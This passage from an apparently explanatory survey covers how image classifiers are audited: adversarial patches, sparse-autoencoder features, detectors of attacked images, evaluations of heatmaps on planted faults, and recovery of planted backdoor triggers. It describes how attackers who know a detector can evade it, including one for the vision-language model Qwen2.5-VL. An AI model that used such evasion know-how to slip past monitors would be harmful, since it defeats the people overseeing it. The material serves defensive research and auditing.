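SNAFUE found natural pictures that worked for all nine pasted-picture attacks that earlier researchers had found on ImageNet networks, and it also found new attacks. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope tended to produce the label "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle, "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both to the training data, presumably because cats often sit in boxes and children often ride tricycles. Other errors seem to come from features that respond to several similar-looking things. Black and white birds produced "killer whale", and red or orange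 cars produced "fiddler crab".

In a larger test, the researchers tried to make the network mislabel images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as each of the five classes it most often confused them with. SNAFUE chose 50,000 patches for these 5,000 pairs of classes, and 6.9% of the patches produced the target label at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real pictures of the target class. Pasting in part of a tricycle is therefore a better way to get the label "tricycle", but SNAFUE's patches are more useful for diagnosis because they usually show something other than the target class.

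SNAFUE did much worse with unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of vehicle or traffic sign, as a rough test of whether a car might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural patches fooled the network at least half the time, while the generated patches usually did. Ordinary objects can still cause these errors occasionally, since 54% of the natural patches fooled the network on at least one picture, and SNAFUE found such a patch for 87 of the 100 pairs of classes.

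### Faults that no dataset contains

No test set can cover every combination of objects. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and its validation set has 50,000 pictures. Even if every picture showed a different pair, about 90% of the pairs would be missing.

A network gives an output for any picture, including combinations of objects that nobody has photographed. Image synthesis can search among such combinations directly by following the gradient towards a chosen error. SNAFUE pastes natural pictures as patches into scenes where they may never have appeared. However, the generator can't draw everything, and SNAFUE can paste only pictures from its collection. An auditor also has to judge whether a combination matters in practice, since a child on a tandem bicycle is more common than a traffic light beside a bee.

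Casper and colleagues have since tested such tools on networks with planted backdoors. Images generated to activate individual inner neurons helped people less than images generated to raise the target class's score directly. The researchers think this is because a network usually recognises a feature through several neurons together, and because many of the neurons they visualised had little to do with the backdoor. Auditors inspecting a network's internals may therefore need a better unit of analysis than the single neuron.

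### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to provide that unit. It takes a layer's activations a and calculates the strengths f of many possible features, usually more than the layer has neurons. It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. In the version that *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) applies to CLIP, training minimises:

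‖rebuilt a − a‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ

All the strengths are zero or positive. The first term makes the rebuilt activations accurate, and the second keeps the total strength low, which tends to leave few features active at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, a total of 7, or with a strength of 5 on the third feature alone. The second term favours the third feature, which would be hard to notice from either neuron separately.

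An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an auditor will understand the features. The same researchers got poorly interpretable features from versions of CLIP trained on the ImageNet-Captions dataset, and used only models trained on another dataset.

If an auditor already suspects a cue, finding its features is straightforward. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training pictures into those with the cue and those without it, and selects every feature j for which:

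average fⱼ with the cue > average fⱼ without the cue + τ

The threshold τ sets how large the difference must be. For example, if the cue is a beach and τ = 0.1, the method selects a feature that averages 0.30 in beach pictures and 0.05 in the others. The researchers then set the selected features to zero and measure how CLIP's accuracy changes for each group of pictures. This tests whether the features affect the output, which a difference in averages cannot show.

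However, the method needs labels for the cue, and it also selects features for anything that tends to appear with the cue. If most of the beach pictures show gulls, it may select a gull feature, and removing that feature could make the model worse at recognising gulls.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular cue has to sort through thousands of features, each of which needs a description. Automatic names can be poor, such as "hertfordshire" for a feature in the fireboat classifier, and a name also leaves out useful information. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes information scope as a second way to describe CLIP's features, and scores each feature by how much it depends on context.

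### Searching and auditing features by name

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, built a tool that names a network's features and lets an auditor search them by text. They tested SemanticLens on neurons, but it also works with sparse autoencoder features.

For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the parts that matter for the activation. A CLIP-like model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. The same model can turn a phrase into a comparable list. To search for "watermark", SemanticLens computes the cosine similarity between the phrase and each neuron, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty phrase. It names each neuron with the best match from a set of labels, or leaves it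 unnamed if no label matches well enough.

An audit needs two lists of phrases for a class, one of valid evidence and one of spurious cues. Each neuron gets a score for each list, based on its best match:

score = highest similarity to any phrase on the list − similarity to an empty phrase

Suppose a neuron used for "ox" has a similarity of 0.31 to "palm tree", 0.22 to "curved horns" and 0.24 to the empty phrase. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity gives a spurious score of 0.07 and a valid score of −0.02, so the audit flags the neuron. SemanticLens also uses relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the class score, so the auditor can ignore those that contribute little. If an important neuron matches neither list, the auditor has to look at its pictures, a check for unexpected cues that TCAV lacks.

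Dreyer and colleagues audited a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and found that neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to its "ox" score. They then generated pictures of these cues without an ox and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox pictures. With one cue at a time, the AUC was above 0.98, so the real ox pictures almost always scored higher. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91. The real ox pictures still usually scored higher, but "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of the generated pictures.

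The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found that the network used at least one spurious or background feature in every one. Examples include snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The network may still get some of these classes right, since snow, for example, is reasonable evidence for a shovel. The test with generated pictures covered only the ox.

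The names also depend on the CLIP-like model that produces them. If written words mislead that model as they do CLIP, it could name a neuron after text in the pictures when the neuron responds to something else. It could also repeat CLIP's stereotypes about groups of people. An auditor should therefore look at the pictures behind a neuron's name before using that name as evidence of bias.

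## Recognising an image that has been attacked

An auditor usually examines a classifier before anyone relies on it. The auditor has correct labels, often the weights, and enough time to attack the model. Once the classifier is in use, a person or program may have to decide whether an incoming picture has been attacked, without knowing its correct label or having a clean copy to compare it with. Researchers have tried to help by showing explanations to people and by feeding them to automatic detectors.

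### Do explanations help people reject a wrong label?

Stock and Cisse tested whether people would accept the wrong labels that a network gives to attacked pictures. They used pictures from 20 ImageNet classes and the attack that cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Online workers saw an attacked picture with the network's wrong label and said whether the label was relevant. Five workers judged each picture, and a label counted as accepted if at least four of them said yes. In a separate study, held three days apart from the first, workers saw only the eight regions that LIME marked as most important for the wrong label. Workers accepted the wrong label for 22.01% of the whole pictures and 30.80% of the LIME versions.

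This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so if the attack worked about as often on these 20 classes as on the full set, the workers judged roughly 690 pictures. The gap would then be more than three standard errors.

Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the effect of an attack, because people can see what the network based its answer on. In one example, the attack changed the label of a jeep to "ambulance" by making the network rely more on a red cross in the picture. In another, LIME showed which object had led to the label "tripod", which most workers had not accepted when they saw the whole picture.

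The same numbers could also mean that explanations make a wrong answer more convincing. Stock and Cisse say that the LIME regions for pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb" by the network created an ambiguous context in which the wrong label seemed plausible. A few bathroom tiles cut out of their surroundings could also pass for a honeycomb. In either case, the explanations made people less likely to object to the label, so they did not work as a warning.

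More data could separate the two readings:

- Other people could list the objects in each picture without seeing the network's label. If the extra acceptances came mostly from pictures that really contain the labelled object, the explanations informed people. If they came from the other pictures, the explanations misled them.
- Some workers could see eight random regions, which would measure the effect of hiding most of the picture.
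- Some could see the whole picture with LIME's regions outlined, which is closer to how a real user would see an explanation.
- The researchers could mix in clean pictures with correct labels and ask which labels to trust. A useful explanation should widen the gap in trust between right and wrong labels.

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reports that heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's mistakes, especially on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. This is some evidence that heatmaps could help people recognise an attacked image, but predicting a classifier's answer is a different task from noticing tampering. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a case where a human check would fail. If a doctor has already made a wrong diagnosis, an attacker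 can make the model agree with it, and the doctor then has no reason to suspect the image.

### Explanations as alarm signals

A program can look for statistical oddities in an explanation that a person would miss. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, mask one pixel at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls, much as Kang and colleagues later did with patches. They then measure the spread of these scores, φ, by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

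IQR = Q₀.₇₅(φ) − Q₀.₂₅(φ)

The detector flags a picture if the interquartile range (IQR) of its scores is above a threshold. To allow 5% false alarms, the operator sets the threshold at the value that 5% of clean pictures exceed. Suppose the middle half of the scores runs from −0.001 to 0.001 for a clean picture and from −0.010 to 0.012 for its attacked copy. The IQRs are 0.002 and 0.022, so a threshold of 0.005 flags only the attacked copy.

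The rule works because many attacks make the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves the picture just past the boundary between two classes, where masking a single pixel can noticeably change the probability. An attacker can avoid this by changing the picture further, until the network is confident in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the spread for neurons in the middle layers, and train a simple classifier to combine the results. This version caught 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures altered by an attack that searches for a very small change, with 5% false alarms. It caught 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

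Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, use SHAP values to detect attacked images. A neuron's SHAP value is its average contribution to a class score across different combinations of the other neurons. For each image, the researchers compute these values for the second-to-last layer and all ten classes. In one example, an image of a car altered to be classified as a cat kept part of the usual pattern for cars and gained part of the pattern for cats. A network trained to detect such mixtures reached an AUC of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and it also worked on attack methods that were not in its training data.

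Both detectors learn from attacked pictures, so the developer has to guess which attacks to include. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (*PASA*, 2024) set their detector's thresholds using only clean pictures. The detector adds random noise to a picture and measures how much the class scores and the heatmap change. On handwritten digits, they expect these to change more for attacked pictures than for clean ones. On more complex photographs, they expect the opposite, because a clean photograph often lies near a class boundary, while an attacked one may lie far from anything in the training data. An operator therefore has to calibrate each signal for the data and the kind of disturbance, since unstable output doesn't always indicate an attack.

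### Heatmaps that collapse onto a patch

An adversarial patch has to overpower whatever else is in the scene. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turn this into a test:

1. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label and cut out the region it marks. Make further versions that leave out areas supporting other likely labels.
2. Paste the region onto 100 clean pictures and count how many change to the suspicious label.
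3. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and record the classifier's average confidence.
4. Flag the original picture if the two results lie far enough outside a curve fitted to clean pictures.

The noise serves as a control, as it did for the baseball patches. If one region changes 90 of the 100 pictures to "toaster", while noise of the same shape leaves the average confidence at 0.9, the region's content must be responsible. If another region changes 60 pictures but noise lowers the average confidence to 0.3, that region may mainly be hiding the objects.

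Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the "toaster" sticker. It detected 333 of the 338 pictures in which the sticker fooled VGG16, or 98.5%, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. In a video of a banana, it detected the printed sticker in 93.7% of the 541 frames that contained it, but wrongly flagged 9.8% of the 610 frames without it.

SentiNet was also tested against attackers who knew how it works. Someone who can change every pixel can make the Grad-CAM heatmap look almost any way they like, but SentiNet assumes that the attacker controls only the patch. Under that assumption, changes to the patch that shrank the heatmap also made the attack less effective. This trade-off is a better reason to trust a detector than an unusual statistic, because the attacker has to weaken the attack to avoid detection. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that make faint changes across the whole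 image.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, but attacks on a real system may be rare. If a share π of pictures are attacks, the detector catches a share T of them, and it wrongly flags a share F of clean pictures, the chance that an alarm is real is:

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures a day and 100 of them are attacks. The table uses the detection rates Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

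| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 999 | 7.9% |
| 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

With the 5% threshold, staff would have to check about 52 pictures for each real attack. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real while it still catches 86 attacks. Confirming that rate would require far more than the 1,000 clean pictures Yang and colleagues tested, because a detector that good would raise only about one false alarm on them.

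On video, a majority vote over several frames can reduce false alarms. Chou and colleagues report that voting over ten frames of the banana video removed the errors in both the clean and the attacked footage. Voting works when the errors are scattered, but if a particular camera angle sets off the detector, all ten frames could be wrong.

### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors with high reported detection rates can also fail when other researchers test them. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector for face recognition that strengthens the neurons tied to features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags a picture if the predicted identity changes. They reported that it caught an average of 94% of attacked pictures across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks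 Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, re-tested it and found a detection rate of 0%. The detector was therefore less likely to flag Carlini's attacked pictures than ordinary ones, even though the attack was made without taking the detector into account.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reports that the detector still caught Carlini's attack with different settings, and criticises both earlier evaluations. But it found that the detector was very sensitive to its settings. An operator would have to choose them before seeing the attack, and an attacker who learned the new settings could adapt, so the original claim remains unproven.

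The detector's premise is also doubtful. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) summarises it as the idea that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks also use patterns people cannot see when classifying ordinary pictures, a prediction can be correct without relying on understandable features.

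Any detector that relies on an explanation has a related weakness, because the explanation comes from the same network as the label and an attacker with the weights can try to manipulate both. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) found that a wrong label can come with a normal-looking heatmap, probably because the heatmap describes only part of what the classifier does.

Carlini advises finding out why an attack failed before concluding that a defence works, since the attack may have been weak or badly applied. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) add that researchers should attack each detector directly, include attacks it was not trained on, check that every change stays within the perturbation budget, and report how often the attacks succeed.

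*FeatureLens* (2025) detects attacked images from 51 measures of their frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, without using the classifier's internals. Its main tests use three standard gradient attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into Qwen2.5-VL, a chatbot that accepts images. It selects the 256 features whose activity rises most in attacked images, then flags any image that activates unusually many of them. When tested on a different dataset from the one used to choose the features, the version that combined several layers usually caught over 90% of attacks, and over 90% of its alarms were real.

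The firewall's features are evidence that attacks leave a trace inside the model. The trace seems to be spread across many features, since the detector needed at least 128 to work consistently. But the three test settings varied only the pictures or the attack method, and the attacker never knew about the detector. The 2% false-alarm target is also imprecise, because the researchers set the threshold using 100 clean pictures, only about two of which lie above it.

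Two studies from October 2026 include attackers who know the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also trains its detector on one gradient attack and reports strong detection of four others. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to another, warns that detectors that seem reliable against fixed attacks can often be bypassed.

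Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own results show how hard the problem still is. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both networks. If the classifier predicts label ŷ, the detector computes:

suspicion = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

An image is suspicious if the verifier gives little support to the classifier's answer. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate when the attacker knew both networks. SVHN contains house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

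| Dataset | Budget on each pixel value (∞-norm) | Budget on the total change (2-norm) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The verifier was trained only on attacks with the ∞-norm budget. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it flagged pictures attacked under the 2-norm budget less often than clean ones. The better result on STL-10 may be partly due to its larger pictures, in which the same total budget allows a smaller average change to each pixel value.

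Under the ∞-norm budget, the verifier still did much better than the older detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way. They used patterns of internal activations to make the training attacks harder to recognise, but removing this step made little difference to detection. Most of the benefit came from training the verifier against an attacker who targets it.

### Tracing an attack through the neurons

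Once someone knows that a picture is an attack, other tools can show what the attack did inside the network. Bluff, which Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built for InceptionV1, compares a set of clean pictures with attacked versions. For each neuron, it takes the highest activation anywhere in each picture and then the median over all the pictures:

excitation = median for attacked pictures − median for clean pictures

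If a neuron's median rises from 0.5 to 2.0, its excitation is 1.5. A negative value means the attack suppressed the neuron. Bluff draws the most affected neurons and their strongest connections as a graph, with example pictures for each neuron. Because it needs clean pictures for comparison, it suits an auditor studying an attack better than an operator judging a single upload.

When Das and colleagues made the network label pandas "armadillo", the attack excited a neuron that detects small brown birds, along with neurons that detect scales and bumps. When they made it label diamondback snakes "vine snake", the attack excited neurons that detect blue things, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. A person looking only for green or snake-like features would have missed these neurons.

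Weaker attacks appeared to use more unrelated neurons than stronger ones. In the snake example, Bluff showed 28 neurons that were important only in attacked pictures when the attack was weak, and 9 when it was strong. The counts were 42 and 16 for ambulances labelled "street sign", and 29 and 8 for the pandas. This fits the idea that small disturbances to many features can add up. However, Bluff displays only the most active neurons in each layer. A strong attack may still activate the unrelated neurons but activate the target's own features more, so that the unrelated ones drop off the list.

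An earlier tool, AEVis, also shows what the network stops detecting. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses it to trace an attack on panda pictures. The network no longer detected the panda's ears, so a later layer failed to detect its face. In one picture, the network also detected a monkey's face in the top right corner.

In another photograph from the same study, of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active neuron detected the ball, which had little to do with the label "sheepdog". AEVis therefore combines activations with gradients. Bluff ranks neurons by activation alone, so the blue-bird neuron could be very active without contributing much to "vine snake". To test whether it contributes, an auditor could run the attacked picture through the network while holding that neuron at its value for the clean picture, and check whether the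 original label returns. Das and colleagues left this kind of editing and formal user studies to future work.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that both tools use a complicated method to extract pathways and that randomness in the calculation can make the interpretation unstable. The paper's own tool ranks only the neurons in the last convolutional layer by how vulnerable they are to an attack. This is simpler and works on more networks, but it can't show where in the earlier layers the attack began to take effect.

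## Testing the tools on faults planted on purpose

When an auditor uses a heatmap to find that a network relies on a copyright tag, nobody knows how many other faults the heatmap missed. If the auditor finds no faults, either the network is sound or the tool has failed. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a network to have a particular fault. Because they know which networks have the fault, they can count how often a tool finds it and how often the tool reports it in a network that doesn't have it.

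### Checking that the fault is really there

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in networks for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and naming dog breeds. They did this by adding a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

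A network may ignore a cue that it could have used, so the researchers measured each network's dependence with a spurious score. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the network does not already put in the cue's class, then add the cue to each:

spurious score = pictures that move to the cue's class / all pictures tested

Suppose the tag goes with the class "pre-puberty", and a network gives 400 untagged X-rays some other label. The score is 0.90 if adding the tag changes 360 of them to "pre-puberty", and 0.05 if it changes 20.

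Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the three cues. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The wide gap between these thresholds makes it clear which networks are faulty, but it also limits the test to faulty networks that depend on the cue almost completely.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

The researchers then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They made three comparisons:

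- For a known cue, they compared the faulty network's heatmap of a picture containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the faulty and normal networks' heatmaps of a picture without the cue. A high score is bad, because an auditor who has no pictures of the cue would see nothing unusual.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' heatmaps of a picture containing the cue. A high score is bad, because the normal network would appear to rely on a cue that it ignores.

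The table gives results for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a version of the pixel gradient that discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass.

| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

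Heatmaps could therefore mark a tag when the picture contained one, and the results for stripes were similar, but heatmaps failed on the blur even when it was present. They also marked tags that a network did not use. On the dog pictures, the normal network's gradient heatmaps matched the ideal "tag only" heatmap slightly better than the faulty network's did (0.76 versus 0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no reliable warning of an unknown cue. The unknown-cue scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a score of 0.37 means that the two networks' heatmaps were not very alike, and two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. An auditor usually has only one network and would not know which differences matter.

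TCAV, the concept test, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, the scores did not differ significantly between the faulty and normal networks. The researchers also tried ACE, a tool that cuts pictures into segments and uses them as concepts, so that nobody has to name the cue. ACE separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the test examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

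Influence functions, a third kind of tool, estimate which training pictures most affected the network's answer to a given picture. When the test picture had a tag, a faulty network's most influential training pictures more often had one too. To find the fault this way, an auditor has to choose a tagged picture and notice the shared tag. A common measure of this tool's quality is the share of influential pictures that belong to the right class. That share rose when the network was faulty, so it could give an auditor false confidence.

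### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

A more basic test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its heatmaps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Heatmaps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation heatmaps therefore could not have shown what the network had learned.

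Some tools multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture itself appears in the heatmap. In a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero. The product there is zero whatever the gradient is, so the heatmap will always show the digit. In the experiment, people could still make out a bird in such heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the positive and negative values were scrambled.

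The researchers also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence. Its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. This probably explains its results on the hospital tag, since a tool that outlines every sharp-edged object will outline the tag whether or not the network relies on it.

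Later work showed that these checks have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that heatmaps made of random noise pass easily, since they hardly resemble one another to begin with. A tool that passes may therefore be useless, but an auditor can still use the check as a quick first filter, preferably on pictures from the auditor's own task.

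### What people noticed

The 2022 team tested whether the tools help people by asking 200 participants to judge networks that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups which spurious cues to look for. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad heatmaps average the gradient over noisy copies of a picture.

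| Tool | Not told, normal network | Not told, faulty network | Told, normal network | Told, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network's labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had not been told about the cues did not reject the faulty network, whichever tool they used. Among those who had been told, only the people using TCAV rejected it. The tools may still have had some effect, because the uninformed group gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with any tool and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures gave the normal network a 3 too. The medians are also rough, since people who knew about the cues and saw only labels rated the faulty network above the normal one for no obvious reason.

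This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, in which LIME's heatmaps helped students notice the snow. But the snow was conspicuous, and the ten pictures included the two most revealing errors, whereas an auditor has to find such pictures first.

### Signals that only a program can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the tools do pick up unknown cues, but in a form that people often can't see. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score. Guessing gives 50%, so a clearly higher score means that the explanations contain information about the fault.

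The three cues were a small square, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole picture. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 140 of these networks and tested it on the other 60. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Shapes in a 3D scene |
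|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 71.7% to 83.1% | 98.7% to 100% |
| Influential training pictures | 79.5% to 88.7% | 67.5% to 86.7% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 70.7% to 74.4% | 56.9% to 72.0% |

In the 3D scenes, the classifier was at least 98.4% accurate even on heatmaps of pictures that lacked the cue and did not belong to its class. A person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

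Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier measures, using a simple test that compared an ideal heatmap with one made of pure noise. The known-cue measure scored the ideal heatmap 1.000 and the noise 0.965, while the divergence scores were 82.3% and 51.2%. Structural similarity can therefore make a useless heatmap look nearly perfect. How large this problem is probably depends on how the heatmaps are scaled, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two random images.

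The reply shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to use it. The classifier had 70 labelled examples of networks with the same fault it had to detect, while an auditor has one network and no such examples. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on the square or the stripe, then check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise.

### Measuring the degree of bias

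An auditor who finds a bias may also need to know how serious it is. Tong and Kagal tested this in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* by training five networks to tell doctors from nurses, each on pictures with a different proportion of men and women. The share of women among the nurses always matched the share of men among the doctors.

The researchers inspected 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps per network and counted those that highlighted the face, the hair or gendered headwear. For TCAV, they took the difference between the scores for "men" and "women". The table compares both measures with the gap in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation.

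| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap, in points | Heatmaps marking gendered features | Difference in TCAV scores, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The share of suspicious heatmaps hardly changed, although the accuracy gap varied from 2.0 to 25.9 points. (The paper's accuracies imply a gap of 4.0 for the balanced network, not 2.0, but this matters little.) TCAV separated the balanced network from the others but couldn't rank the others. It measured a larger difference for a network with a gap of 3.7 points than for one with a gap of 25.9.

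Another measure, which compares the error rates for men and women on only the pictures whose heatmaps mark gendered features, did better. It ranked the five networks by bias almost correctly, swapping only the two most biased. But it requires the gender and the correct label for every picture, and an auditor who has those can calculate the accuracy gap directly. Tong and Kagal conclude that the tools estimate the degree of bias worse than a manual audit does and save little work. Heatmaps might save time when an auditor has to check several attributes at once, but in their test most heatmaps showed only the strongest bias.

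The example pictures of men and women that defined the gender concept were also mostly white, so the TCAV scores partly measured race.

### Guessing a planted trigger

A backdoor is a harder test because its trigger has no natural connection to the label. Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors of three types in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

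| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the picture | A fork produces "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one class. For example, a green star made the classifier label a wallet as an "orangutan" but was designed to have no effect on other objects.

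The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on the patches and made the task easy by using pictures that already contained the trigger. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location and did the same for an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better than it on average. The measure may be a little harsh, because a heatmap that marks only the eyes and mouth of a smiley face matches a filled-in square poorly, but the edge detector has the same disadvantage.

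Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble new images and need no pictures of the trigger. They showed the images to 1,000 people. Each method was assigned 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. For each backdoor, people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method reached 50%. The best were SNAFUE, two related methods that build patches with an image generator, and one way of drawing the target class. TABOR, a tool designed to recover backdoor triggers, showed no convincing sign of success. People scored highest when they saw all nine methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant. None of the methods generally helped people identify the style triggers.

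Real audits don't come with a list of eight candidates, so these scores probably overstate what an untrained person could find without one. The participants were members of the public, so an expert might do better.

### The 2024 competition

In a later competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested experts as well, inviting researchers to beat the previous best score of 49% on the same 12 backdoors. One team set a new record with an improved patch generator. Every method still failed on the styles, but across the original tests and the competition, several methods had helped people find all of the patches and natural objects.

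The competitors also had to identify four secret triggers, each a natural object, without a list of options to choose from. These backdoors were fairly weak, working on 17.6% to 40% of pictures.

| Method | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (the record-setting patch generator) | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs (concept tests defined by words) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (a patch refined by an image generator) | 3 of 4 |
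| Prototype Generation (drawings of a class) | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

The results are encouraging because the teams had no list of answers to choose from. But both teams that found all four compared the faulty network with a clean one trained for the same task. TextCAVs, for instance, looks for words that affect the faulty network much more than the clean one, which filters out the thousands of ordinary associations the two share. This approach suits planted backdoors better than natural bias. An auditor with a company's only X-ray classifier may have no clean version, and a second network trained on the same X-rays would probably learn the same spurious cues.

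### Are planted faults easier to find?

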